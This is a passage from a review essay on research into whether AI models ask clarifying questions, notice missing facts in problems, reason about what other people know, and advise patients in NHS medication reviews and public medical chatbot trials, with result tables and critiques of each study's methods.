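Of the 210 pairs of model and task, 61 (29%) had negative scores. Although the models had instructions to ask questions, they asked only about 1.5 on average.

Models that asked more questions tended to match the user's preferences better (a correlation of 0.445). But when Li and colleagues made the models ask a fixed number of questions, up to eight, the extra questions improved the match on social tasks and worsened it on mathematics and science.

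### Whether reasoning models did worse

Li and colleagues note that some older models beat newer ones, and suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the newer models less adaptable. Their published scores give little support to the idea that reasoning models fail as a class. These are the averages over the ten tasks for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average score | Tasks with a negative score |
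|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Yes | 19.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 12.7 | 1 |
| o1 | Yes | 7.5 | 1 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 4.3 | 3 |
| o3 | Yes | −5.3 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −5.8 | 5 |
| o3-mini | Yes | −9.0 | 9 |

The five reasoning models average 3.5 and the other two average 3.4. The reasoning model o3 and the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 have negative scores on the same five tasks. Among all 21 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash (22.7) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (20.9), which are older models without reasoning training, have the highest averages, but o4-mini, a reasoning model, comes third.

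None of these averages is very stable, because the score's denominator is the gap between the oracle and baseline grades, and the score can vary widely when that gap is small. One result of −50.4, on a set of logic puzzles, accounts for nearly all of o3's negative average.

Tailoring the explanation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems in the baseline condition, 61.8% in the oracle condition and 60.1% in the discovery condition. The fall in the oracle condition, where the models did not need to ask anything, was two-thirds as large as the fall in the discovery condition. Accuracy fell most on competition mathematics and rose on a test of common sense. Li and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models rely on a narrow set of solution methods, which fail when a user needs a different approach.

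That is plausible, but the accuracy figures combine models with and without such training, so we can't use them to test it. One of the paper's examples of a correct answer turning wrong comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model. The prompts may also have contributed, since the last instruction in the discovery condition was to treat matching the user's preferences as the primary goal.

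A more basic limitation is that PrefDisco covers users' preferences but not their circumstances. The answer to the floral designer's problem was 252 students in all three conditions, whatever the model asked her.

### Problems with a piece missing

In an incomplete mathematics problem, as in the tenant's case, the correct answer depends on the missing fact. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and checked by hand that nobody could still solve them. They gave a model credit if it pointed out the gap and then either declined to answer or asked for the missing fact. The table shows how often each model did so, and how many tokens it wrote:

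| Model | Reasoning model? | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, incomplete problem | Flagged the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times as much when a number was missing, and most of them flagged the gap less often than the non-reasoning models, which wrote about the same amount either way. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked only "What is the value of a?" It wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2.

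The two Qwen models offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and the one trained on R1's text flagged the gap little more than half as often as the other. But o1 flagged it more often than any other model, so extended reasoning does not necessarily make a model worse at flagging gaps. The non-reasoning models also missed about half of the gaps. On a small set of competition problems, GPT-4o flagged only 15.4% and o1 30.8%.

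When DeepSeek-R1 failed, it had usually noticed the gap. Fan and colleagues examined its reasoning step by step and found that in 95.5% of cases it had expressed doubt about whether the problem was solvable, typically by the second step. It then reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant, doubted the guess and started again, and usually gave an answer in the end. Researchers cannot tell from recordings of doctors whether people do the same, because the recordings don't show whether a doctor who passed over a red flag had noticed it.

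*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. While reasoning, the model identified the problem with nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but it still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training that rewards correct final answers without limiting length, and then spreads when developers train other models on a reasoning model's text. To test whether it spreads this way, they trained a small Qwen model on 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. The model then wrote much longer answers to the school problems and flagged fewer gaps. This is good evidence that a model can learn the habit from very few examples. It is weaker evidence about reasoning training in general, because R1 had flagged the gap in only 6% of its responses to those formulas, so most of the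 training examples showed a model failing to flag it.

### Inventing the question

In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on 1,311 incomplete problems. Some lacked a fact, and others lacked a goal, meaning they described a situation but not what to solve for.

When given only the problem, the models asked for more information about a quarter of the time. Explicitly telling them to ask if necessary raised this to about half. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from 21% to 49% on one set of problems with a missing fact, and from 4% to 49% on the matching set with a missing goal. Even with this instruction, the models asked about complete problems less than 9% of the time. Another AI grader judged that at least 85% of their questions about missing facts addressed the main gap in the problem.

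The two models whose reasoning the researchers could read, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, usually made up a goal when a problem lacked one. They did so in more than 90% of the cases where they failed to ask for one. One prompt was only the sentence "The problem must be solved without the use of a calculator." DeepSeek-R1 made up a triangle with coordinates for its three corners and correctly calculated its area as 17/2.

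When a fact was missing, these two models recognised that they ought to ask in only about a fifth to a quarter of their failures. This figure is not directly comparable with the 95.5% that Fan and colleagues report, which counts any doubt about whether the problem was solvable, in successes and failures alike. Huang and colleagues counted only explicit recognition that a question was needed, looked only at failures, and checked only the first ten steps of long reasoning. A model may often notice that something is missing without concluding that it should ask the user.

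One of Huang and colleagues' examples resembles a request for practical advice. A user says that their living room is 6 metres long and asks how many 60-centimetre tiles they need in total. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 answered 10, which is enough for only one row. Qwen3 assumed that the room was square and answered 100. OpenAI's o3-mini asked for the width. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through two possible widths and then asked for the actual one, although Huang and colleagues did not count this as asking.

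The main experiment included no models without reasoning training, so it cannot show whether such training made matters worse.

### Training a model to ask

Huang and colleagues came closer to that question by training two versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The training examples came from DeepSeek-R1. They consisted of correct solutions to complete problems and sensible questions about incomplete ones. One version learned from R1's final responses alone, and the other also learned from the long reasoning that led to them. The results on problems from one of the two test sources were:

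| Trained on | Asked when a fact was missing | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked about a complete problem | Solved complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses only | 78% | 95% | 4% | 73% |
| Reasoning and responses | 57% | 63% | 1% | 81% |

Learning to reason at length made the model better at solving problems but worse at asking questions about them. The version trained on responses alone also asked a few more unnecessary questions, but these account for only a small part of the difference. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma between asking questions and the current style of deep thinking.

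This is some of the most direct evidence that long reasoning can make a model less likely to ask, because the two versions started from the same model and learned from the same problems. But it concerns one small model that learned to reason by imitating R1 rather than through RLVR. R1 asked only about half the time, so the small model may have picked up R1's tendency not to ask.

Learning to ask also did not appear to make the model worse at solving problems. A version trained only on the solutions to complete problems solved no more of them than the version that had also learned to ask. Results from later training are consistent with this. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that two reasoning models were at least as good at hard mathematics after reinforcement learning on incomplete problems as they were before it.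 *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a model that learned to ask better questions while reasoning less.

### How far incomplete mathematics stands in for advice

The mathematics problems are useful as a test because everyone can agree that the tile question has no answer without the width. However, they differ from advice in three ways that make them an uncertain guide to it.

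The mathematics tests are too easy in one respect. A missing number is easier to notice than other missing information because the calculation cannot go ahead without it. The question of which debt to pay first looks complete, and a model can answer it by ranking the debts by interest rate. A model that reliably detects missing numbers might still not ask about the person's rent.

Tests that use textbook or competition problems with missing information may also be too harsh. Such problems almost always contain everything needed to solve them, so a model that finds a gap has some reason to suspect a misprint and guess what the author intended. People who ask for advice often leave things out, and a model could have learned to treat their questions differently.

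The third difference is what counts as a good reply. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts replies to incomplete problems into five types. For the debt question, these would be silently assuming that the tenant has no arrears, stating that assumption, declining to answer, giving a conditional answer ("if you are behind with the rent, pay that first"), and asking. Fan and colleagues gave credit for declining or asking, and Huang and colleagues only for asking. A refusal would help the tenant little, but a conditional answer could prevent an eviction even if the model asked nothing.

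Conditional answers can work well even when a model could have asked. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered ambiguous questions without asking anything, giving long replies that covered several possible meanings. When it used more than minimal reasoning, these answers scored higher than the methods that let a model ask first. This approach depends on the model including the relevant possibility and the reader finding it in a long reply. For the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, the warning came after the weight-loss instructions.

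### Consultations with simulated clients

Some newer tests resemble real advice more closely because they hide facts about the client's situation from the model. *LexPilot* (2026) simulates people with no legal training who seek help with Chinese civil cases and have facts that the model lacks. To check the simulation, legal experts wrote questions for 72 cases. In some questions they asked for a missing fact directly or in everyday language, and in others they only mentioned the relevant legal concept. The simulated clients rarely disclosed the fact when the question only mentioned the concept. Real clients may be more forthcoming, or may not realise that a fact matters, but the result suggests why a model can raise the right topic without getting the fact it needs.

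The quality of the questions also seems to matter more than the number. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports on 38 simulated professional consultations in which the client reveals important information gradually. Across 13 models, the number of rounds explained less than 1% of the variation in success, while a rating of how well the models targeted and ordered their questions explained 76%. The 76% probably overstates the effect of the questions, because a more capable model may both ask better questions and make better use of the replies.

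A model can also keep asking questions for too long. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deduct points for length and for questions that achieve nothing. They find that models with similar success at working out what a user means can differ considerably in when they stop asking.

### Asking, learning and then helping

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, followed the whole sequence from a model's question to its changed advice. In one part of the study, two current models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, each had five turns to offer emotional support to simulated people in distress. The researchers ran the conversations with thinking off, with thinking on, and with their own method.

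Their method presents the conversation to the model as tool use. Each of the model's replies becomes a tool call, and the person's response comes back as the tool's result. Developers already train models to adjust their plans when a tool returns something new, and the method is meant to carry that skill over to conversation. It also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which the ordinary thinking condition discards after each turn.

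In three scenarios, about a job search, a family conflict and a breakup, the researchers counted how often a model asked for a new detail, received it, and used it to give concrete help in its next reply. They did not count general invitations to say more or replies that only repeated the detail.

| Condition | Asked for and got a new detail | Used it in the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 2 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
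| With thinking | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Tool method | 13 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

In one of the successful conversations, DeepSeek learned that a job seeker had no graphic design experience and suggested ways to build a portfolio. When the person found freelance work daunting, it narrowed the advice to a small personal project.

The difference between none and one in 18 is not evidence that thinking does harm. Over all 331 scenarios, both models got higher overall ratings from an AI grader when thinking was on. On a scale from 0 to 4, Qwen's average rose from 1.47 to 1.69 and DeepSeek's from 1.50 to 1.72. Thinking therefore seems to have improved the support somewhat in general, though in these three scenarios it did not lead the models to find out more about the person.

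Chen and colleagues chose the three scenarios in which the tool method had improved the ratings most, so seven in 18 is likely to be well above its usual rate. Its advantage over all 331 scenarios was smaller but consistent, with average ratings of 1.90 for Qwen and 1.92 for DeepSeek.

With the tool method, the models got those higher ratings while writing fewer reasoning tokens per reply than in the ordinary thinking condition, 42% fewer for Qwen and 79% fewer for DeepSeek. The extra memory does not explain the improvement either. When the researchers kept Qwen's earlier reasoning available in an ordinary conversation, its rating was 1.61, slightly lower than with thinking alone. The models' parameters were the same throughout, so both models could already ask for a detail and act on it. Whether they did depended partly on how the researchers presented the conversation.

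## Perspective-taking tests on AI models

A model might fail to ask about a user's life because it treats the information it already has as complete. Researchers have looked for this kind of egocentric failure in models by adapting tests that psychologists use on people.

### The violin task

In a paper for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave AI models Birch and Bloom's task, in which someone moves a violin while its owner is out of the room. Yongsatianchot tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and two older, non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. As in the original, only some prompts included the violin's new location.

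GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the blue container, where the owner had left the violin, in every condition and at every level of effort. People in the original study assigned it 59% to 71%.

The older models did worse, but their errors differed from people's. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35% and spread the rest over the others, as if asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the prompt did not specify the violin's location and about 77% when it did, which is the opposite of a curse of knowledge.

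These results are evidence against applying the human account to models unchanged. If being given the location biased models as it biases people, their answers should have shifted towards that location. Instead, it had no effect on GPT-5's answers and improved GPT-4o's. GPT-4o-mini's main problem was that it did not account for the owner's belief at all.

However, this test used only one story and one company's models, and the story closely resembles a famous psychological test. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict how people would answer, it mentioned research on such tests in about half of its written reasoning. It predicted that people would give the blue container 80% to 85%, overestimating how well they reason. An adviser could make a similar mistake by expecting too much of a client.

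### Judging what other people know

Models show something closer to a curse of knowledge when they judge how hard a question is for someone else. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models rated questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 came closest to the real difficulty levels. The more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than students found them, an error much like that of Hinds's experts.

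*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses the phrase "curse of knowledge" for a related problem. In one set of questions, over 90% of the 21 models tested could solve about a third of the items that students found hardest. When told to act as weaker students, the models kept giving the right answers instead of reproducing those students' mistakes.

In both studies, the stronger models differed from the weaker ones in more than knowledge, so neither study isolates the effect of knowledge. A cleaner test would give one model the same questions with and without the answers, as Tullis and Feder did with students.

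Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, found that models made a clearer error in a word game. Two teammates, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords. Each turn, Alice gives three hints that should let Bob work out a code based on the keywords, while an opponent, Eve, tries to work out the code without knowing the keywords. The researchers had models play Alice and, after the models gave their hints, asked them what Eve would guess.

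Eve guessed the code on about 52% of turns. o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and every other model except the older Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would get it right on nearly every turn. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve has no information to narrow down the 24 possible codes. Stressing in the prompt that she did not know the keywords made no difference.

This looks like a curse of knowledge, since the models answered as if Eve had the same information they did. Yet in a separate test, most of them recognised that another player without the keywords would have guessed different words. They could evidently identify what someone didn't know when asked about it directly, but they did not use this to predict Eve's guess. The study did not include GPT-5, so GPT-5's better result on the violin task could be due to the model or to the easier, more familiar task.

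### Whether reasoning helps with theory of mind

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about reasoning models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three multiple-choice tests. HiToM uses stories about people moving objects. Its questions range from where an object is to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wider mix of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions.

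| Model | Reasoning? | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 60.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 54.7% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| o3 | Yes | 74.7% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 69.4% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 54.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
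| Qwen3-32B | On | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

The reasoning models did better than their counterparts on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO in every pairing, and the results on HiToM were mixed. The two comparisons between Qwen3 models are the most direct.

More reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest, though effort made little difference on the other two tests. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%. Gong and colleagues describe this as a collapse of slow thinking, in which a model keeps rechecking its reasoning until it abandons a correct answer.

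Some of that collapse may be an artefact of a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters at a little over four characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at that same length, so some of its wrong answers could be unfinished.

The answer options also lowered the reasoning models' scores. HiToM lists up to 15, and these models tended to look for a way to justify one of them instead of working through the story. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 62.9% with reasoning on but fell to 51.0% with it off, so reasoning improved its performance without the options after reducing it with them. People who ask for advice don't supply a list of possible answers, so the results without options are more relevant here.

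The effect of reasoning also depends on how many layers of belief a question involves. On HiToM questions about what one character believes, the reasoning model scored higher than its non-reasoning counterpart in every pair. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 76.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 65.0%. On the most deeply nested questions, R1 scored 19.6% and V3 scored 60.8%. The simpler questions are closer to what an adviser does, since an adviser usually needs to know what one person believes and hardly ever what that person thinks a second thinks a third thinks. But reasoning gave no clear advantage on ToMATO's simpler questions about belief, where R1 scored about four points lower than V3.

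De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave short psychological tests to Claude, with thinking on and off, and to three other reasoning models. Almost every model scored close to perfect on the standard stories. On one test of nested beliefs and memory, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

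The difference was larger on stories that de Haan and colleagues had altered to trip models up. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes the label "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Its published scores on the 14 altered questions average 71% with thinking and 50% without. De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning training makes a model more likely to find an answer it could already find, rather than giving it a new ability.

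Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement, because both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. It made few mistakes on de Haan and colleagues' standard stories, including those with deeply nested beliefs. Those stories came with few questions and no long list of options, so a collapse was unlikely to appear. On HiToM, the same model scored only 54.9%. The choice of models may also matter, since Gong and colleagues tested neither Claude nor GPT-5. The two studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Gong and colleagues also found that moderate reasoning can help, since a simple chain-of-thought prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%.

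Reasoning models may also make the opposite mistake to the curse of knowledge and underestimate what someone knows. In one altered story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it after returning. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, and GPT-5 also got it wrong. GPT-5's perfect score on the violin task could therefore be partly due to a tendency to predict a false belief in any story with that structure.

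Older results that de Haan and colleagues reprint from Kim and colleagues support the same conclusion. When o3-mini's reasoning effort went from low to high, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64.0%. The extra reasoning made the model more likely to treat a character as mistaken without making it better at telling when one was. o1, by contrast, became more accurate on true beliefs with more effort.

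### Seeing from another position

Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, often give the camera's view when asked what another viewer sees. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, showed 103 of them a photograph of a card with a toy monkey on the far side and asked what the monkey sees. If the card reads "81" to the camera, the correct option is "18", which is "81" turned upside down. The models chose the camera's view 75.9% of the time and the correct answer 9.0% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

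Writing out the reasoning did not eliminate this bias. One model wrote that the monkey was looking at the back of the card, then concluded that "the number doesn't change". But the published examples come from only three older models, and just one of the three shows an egocentric answer, so they are weak evidence about how reasoning affects the bias. The answer key is also questionable. In the researchers' description, the card stands upright facing the camera, so a monkey behind it would see the blank back or a mirror image, not upside-down characters.

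Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, reduced egocentric bias in an older open model, LLaVA-1.5-13B. They trained the model to use special tokens for either the position of a person's body in the picture or the direction a person or object faces. On pictures where the person faced the camera, so that left and right were reversed, body tokens raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Giving the same information in ordinary words raised it to 85%, and did better than the tokens on real photographs. The original model already had internal units that responded to a person's orientation, so it seems to have had some of the information without using it.

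Spatial perspective-taking tests are weak evidence about advice, because their main difficulty is mental rotation, which an adviser does not have to do. In a further test of 24 models, Wang and colleagues found that the models had 90.4% accuracy at recognising that the monkey's view differed from the camera's, but only 26.1% at rotating the characters and 10.3% on the full problem. Success on the full problem correlated at 0.75 with skill at rotation and at 0.01 with recognising that the views differed.

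### Knowing what someone knows, and using it

Most of these tests use direct questions about a character's mind. Someone who wants advice rarely asks "what do I not know?", so an adviser has to consider it unprompted. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 two-sentence stories to test models both on direct questions and on questions where they had to consider a character's knowledge unprompted. A later version added GPT-5. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

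| Model | Reasoning model? | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 | Yes | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

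GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that Mary could not know about the mould. It still got more than a third of the predictions wrong, and usually called behaviour like hers unreasonable. It judged the characters as if they had the information it had been given, as a curse of knowledge would predict, although it showed no such bias on the violin task. The violin question is explicitly about where the owner will look, but the question about Mary's payment gives no indication that her knowledge matters.

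The last question is somewhat ambiguous, because a model could read it as asking whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. But the models also did badly on the question about what the person will do, which is harder to misread.

Reasoning models judged behaviour better than the large models without reasoning training, but they did not consistently predict it better. Newer reasoning models did not always improve on older ones, as o1 did much worse than o1-preview on both questions. Raising o1's reasoning effort added about one point to each score.

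Gu and colleagues also tried to help three models that had no reasoning training. A general instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8% but did not improve Llama 3.1 405B's. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned through the danger in several steps and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but its reasoning did not account for the fact that the neighbour did not know about the snake.

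Showing a model its own earlier answer about what the person knew worked much better. The accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions rose to 82.8%, and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Claude's accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable rose from 24.9% to 84.1% with this reminder of a fact it already had, but only to 39.4% when it was told to think step by step. The reminder was not enough for GPT-4o, whose accuracy on these judgments reached only 42.2%.

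## Patient records and real users

When researchers write a story or invent a user, they choose the facts that matter and make sure someone knows them. Real medical records can run to hundreds of entries without including the reason for a treatment. Real users leave facts out, mention them late, or ask about something the adviser cannot see.

### Reviewing patients' medicines

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning model on the records of real patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It received each patient's coded history in date order and had to list any problems with the patient's medicines and propose a specific action. An experienced clinician graded its output for 277 patients.

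The clinician judged that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action. The model flagged all 206 and correctly cleared 59 of the other 71. But it got the full list of problems right for only 121 of the 206, and proposed the right action for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 it cleared, its output was fully correct for 130 patients (46.9%), but for only 34% of those who needed action.

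The researchers found 178 separate failures and sorted them by cause:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The model got a medical fact wrong | 25 |
| It was too confident when the record left something uncertain | 51 |
| It applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 |
| It misunderstood how UK healthcare works in practice | 30 |
| It had the right goal but proposed an unsafe way to reach it | 23 |

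Normand and colleagues class everything below the first row as a failure of "contextual reasoning", which gives 153 contextual failures and 25 factual ones. Their category is much broader than contextual error in the research on doctors. Only 49 failures, just over a quarter of all failures, came from not adjusting a guideline to the patient. Many of the others would have been mistakes with any patient. For example, one woman was prescribed two strengths of the blood pressure drug ramipril, and the model recommended stopping the second as a duplicate. She needed both because no single tablet contains her dose of 3.75 mg.

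Some of the 49 also look more like mistakes about the guideline than about the patient. For example, the model recommended a lower dose of a blood thinner for a 68-year-old man because of his kidney function, although the guideline also requires another criterion that he did not meet.

However, the 49 leave out 54 cases in which the model should have found out more before acting. The researchers count these in two other rows of the table. In one case, a 32-year-old woman was taking the contraceptive pill, and her record showed a pregnancy five months earlier. The model recommended that she stop the pill immediately, when it should first have found out whether she was still pregnant. This is a failure of elicitation, though in other cases the missing information would have come from a test or a specialist.

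### Two of the published cases

An 80-year-old woman had coronary heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and documented frailty, with an estimated 69% risk of death. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs. The model listed all four as missing treatments and recommended restarting them. That might have been right for a younger, fitter patient with the same conditions, but the clinician judged that stopping the drugs had been appropriate end-of-life planning.

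Her frailty was in the record, so the model did not need to ask about it. The prompt also included an instruction to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, and a note that very frail patients do not need action over preventive medicines. The model still recommended the standard treatment, so the failure was in weighing, one of the four steps in good advice.

The other patient was a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes. Her record showed high blood sugar and a glucose sensor but no insulin prescription. The model treated the record as complete and recommended starting insulin urgently. People with type 1 diabetes cannot survive long without insulin, so the clinician concluded that she must already be getting it from a hospital, whose prescriptions do not appear in a GP's records.

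### How far the NHS results can be trusted

Some of the overconfidence may have come from the instructions. The prompt required a specific action that would directly resolve the problem, and a referral to a specialist was not enough on its own. The model also had to answer in one pass, without asking questions or looking anything up. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the failures.

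The grades come from a single clinician, who could see the model's output while judging each patient, which probably increased agreement between the clinician and the model. The researchers ran the model ten times on each patient to estimate how consistently it flagged the same people. By that estimate, another run would have missed about seven of the 206 patients with a problem, so the perfect detection rate is partly luck. Output quality also varied widely between runs, so the model might have handled either of the two women correctly on another attempt.

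The records contained no free-text clinical notes, where a doctor might write down what a patient wants or why a treatment stopped, so they are a poor test of whether a model notices money problems or caregiving duties. The clinician had the same records and also had to infer the reasons.

Most of the patients were also atypical. The researchers chose 100 of the original 300 because their prescriptions matched a known safety warning, and another 100 because they were similarly complex. The model did worse with complex patients, averaging 0.83 out of 1 for those on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, so it would probably get more than 46.9% of patients fully right in an ordinary population.

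No doctor or pharmacist reviewed the same patients without the model, which is the biggest gap for a comparison with human experts. Doctors make contextual errors too, and we don't know whether they would have made more or fewer here. A clinician estimated that 92% of the model's mistakes would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it.

### Members of the public using chatbots

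The NHS model worked from a record, so its results could not show how well a model advises someone who has to explain their own situation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined being the patient. Examples from the University of Oxford (2026), which led the trial, include a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath.

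Participants had to choose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot did better at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing the right action.

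Part of the problem was missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed. Users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. The participants had the whole scenario in front of them, but they may not have known which symptoms mattered. A doctor would normally ask about symptoms for this reason.

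However, missing information explains less than half of the drop in accuracy at naming conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, so accuracy had already fallen by about 26 percentage points at that stage. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones. An adviser can therefore learn enough about a person and still fail to help if the person cannot tell which part of the reply applies to them.

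Everyone in the trial lived in the UK, but in one conversation a model told a participant to call a partial US phone number and also recommended Australia's emergency number. In another case, two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. The model correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers do not report how common such mistakes were.

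The trial is better evidence about eliciting information than about attention to people's lives, because the missing facts were mainly symptoms. Participants were also paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness, and a person who really had a frightening headache might describe it either more or less carefully.

### What simulated patients miss

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the rates for real participants. Their choices were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

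The simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted people's choices of action and did not predict at all how often people named a relevant condition, so they were little help in showing which scenarios people would find hard. Simulated conversations used to test whether models ask questions may also be misleading, because a simulated user may be more forthcoming than a person and better at using the reply. The comparison covers only ten scenarios and one way of prompting one 2024 model, so a better simulation might predict people's results more accurately.

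Simulations can include users who say little, and they allow tests of newer models. In one of the simulated consultations in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a patient with an eyesight problem tells GPT-6 Sol that they would like to focus on what to do next. The model provides next steps, and the conversation ends before the model asks about earlier vision correction or changes in near vision. It followed the patient's request without getting facts it needed. A real patient could easily make the same request, but one simulated case cannot show how often it would have this effect.

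### Assuming what nobody has established

Real users also ask questions that a text-based simulation would be unlikely to produce, because a simulated patient doesn't handle physical objects. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients, with an average age of 72, as they practised dressing a mock wound on the face. The patients wore a smartwatch and could ask a voice assistant for help. A researcher operated the assistant, which gave instructions for each of 14 steps.

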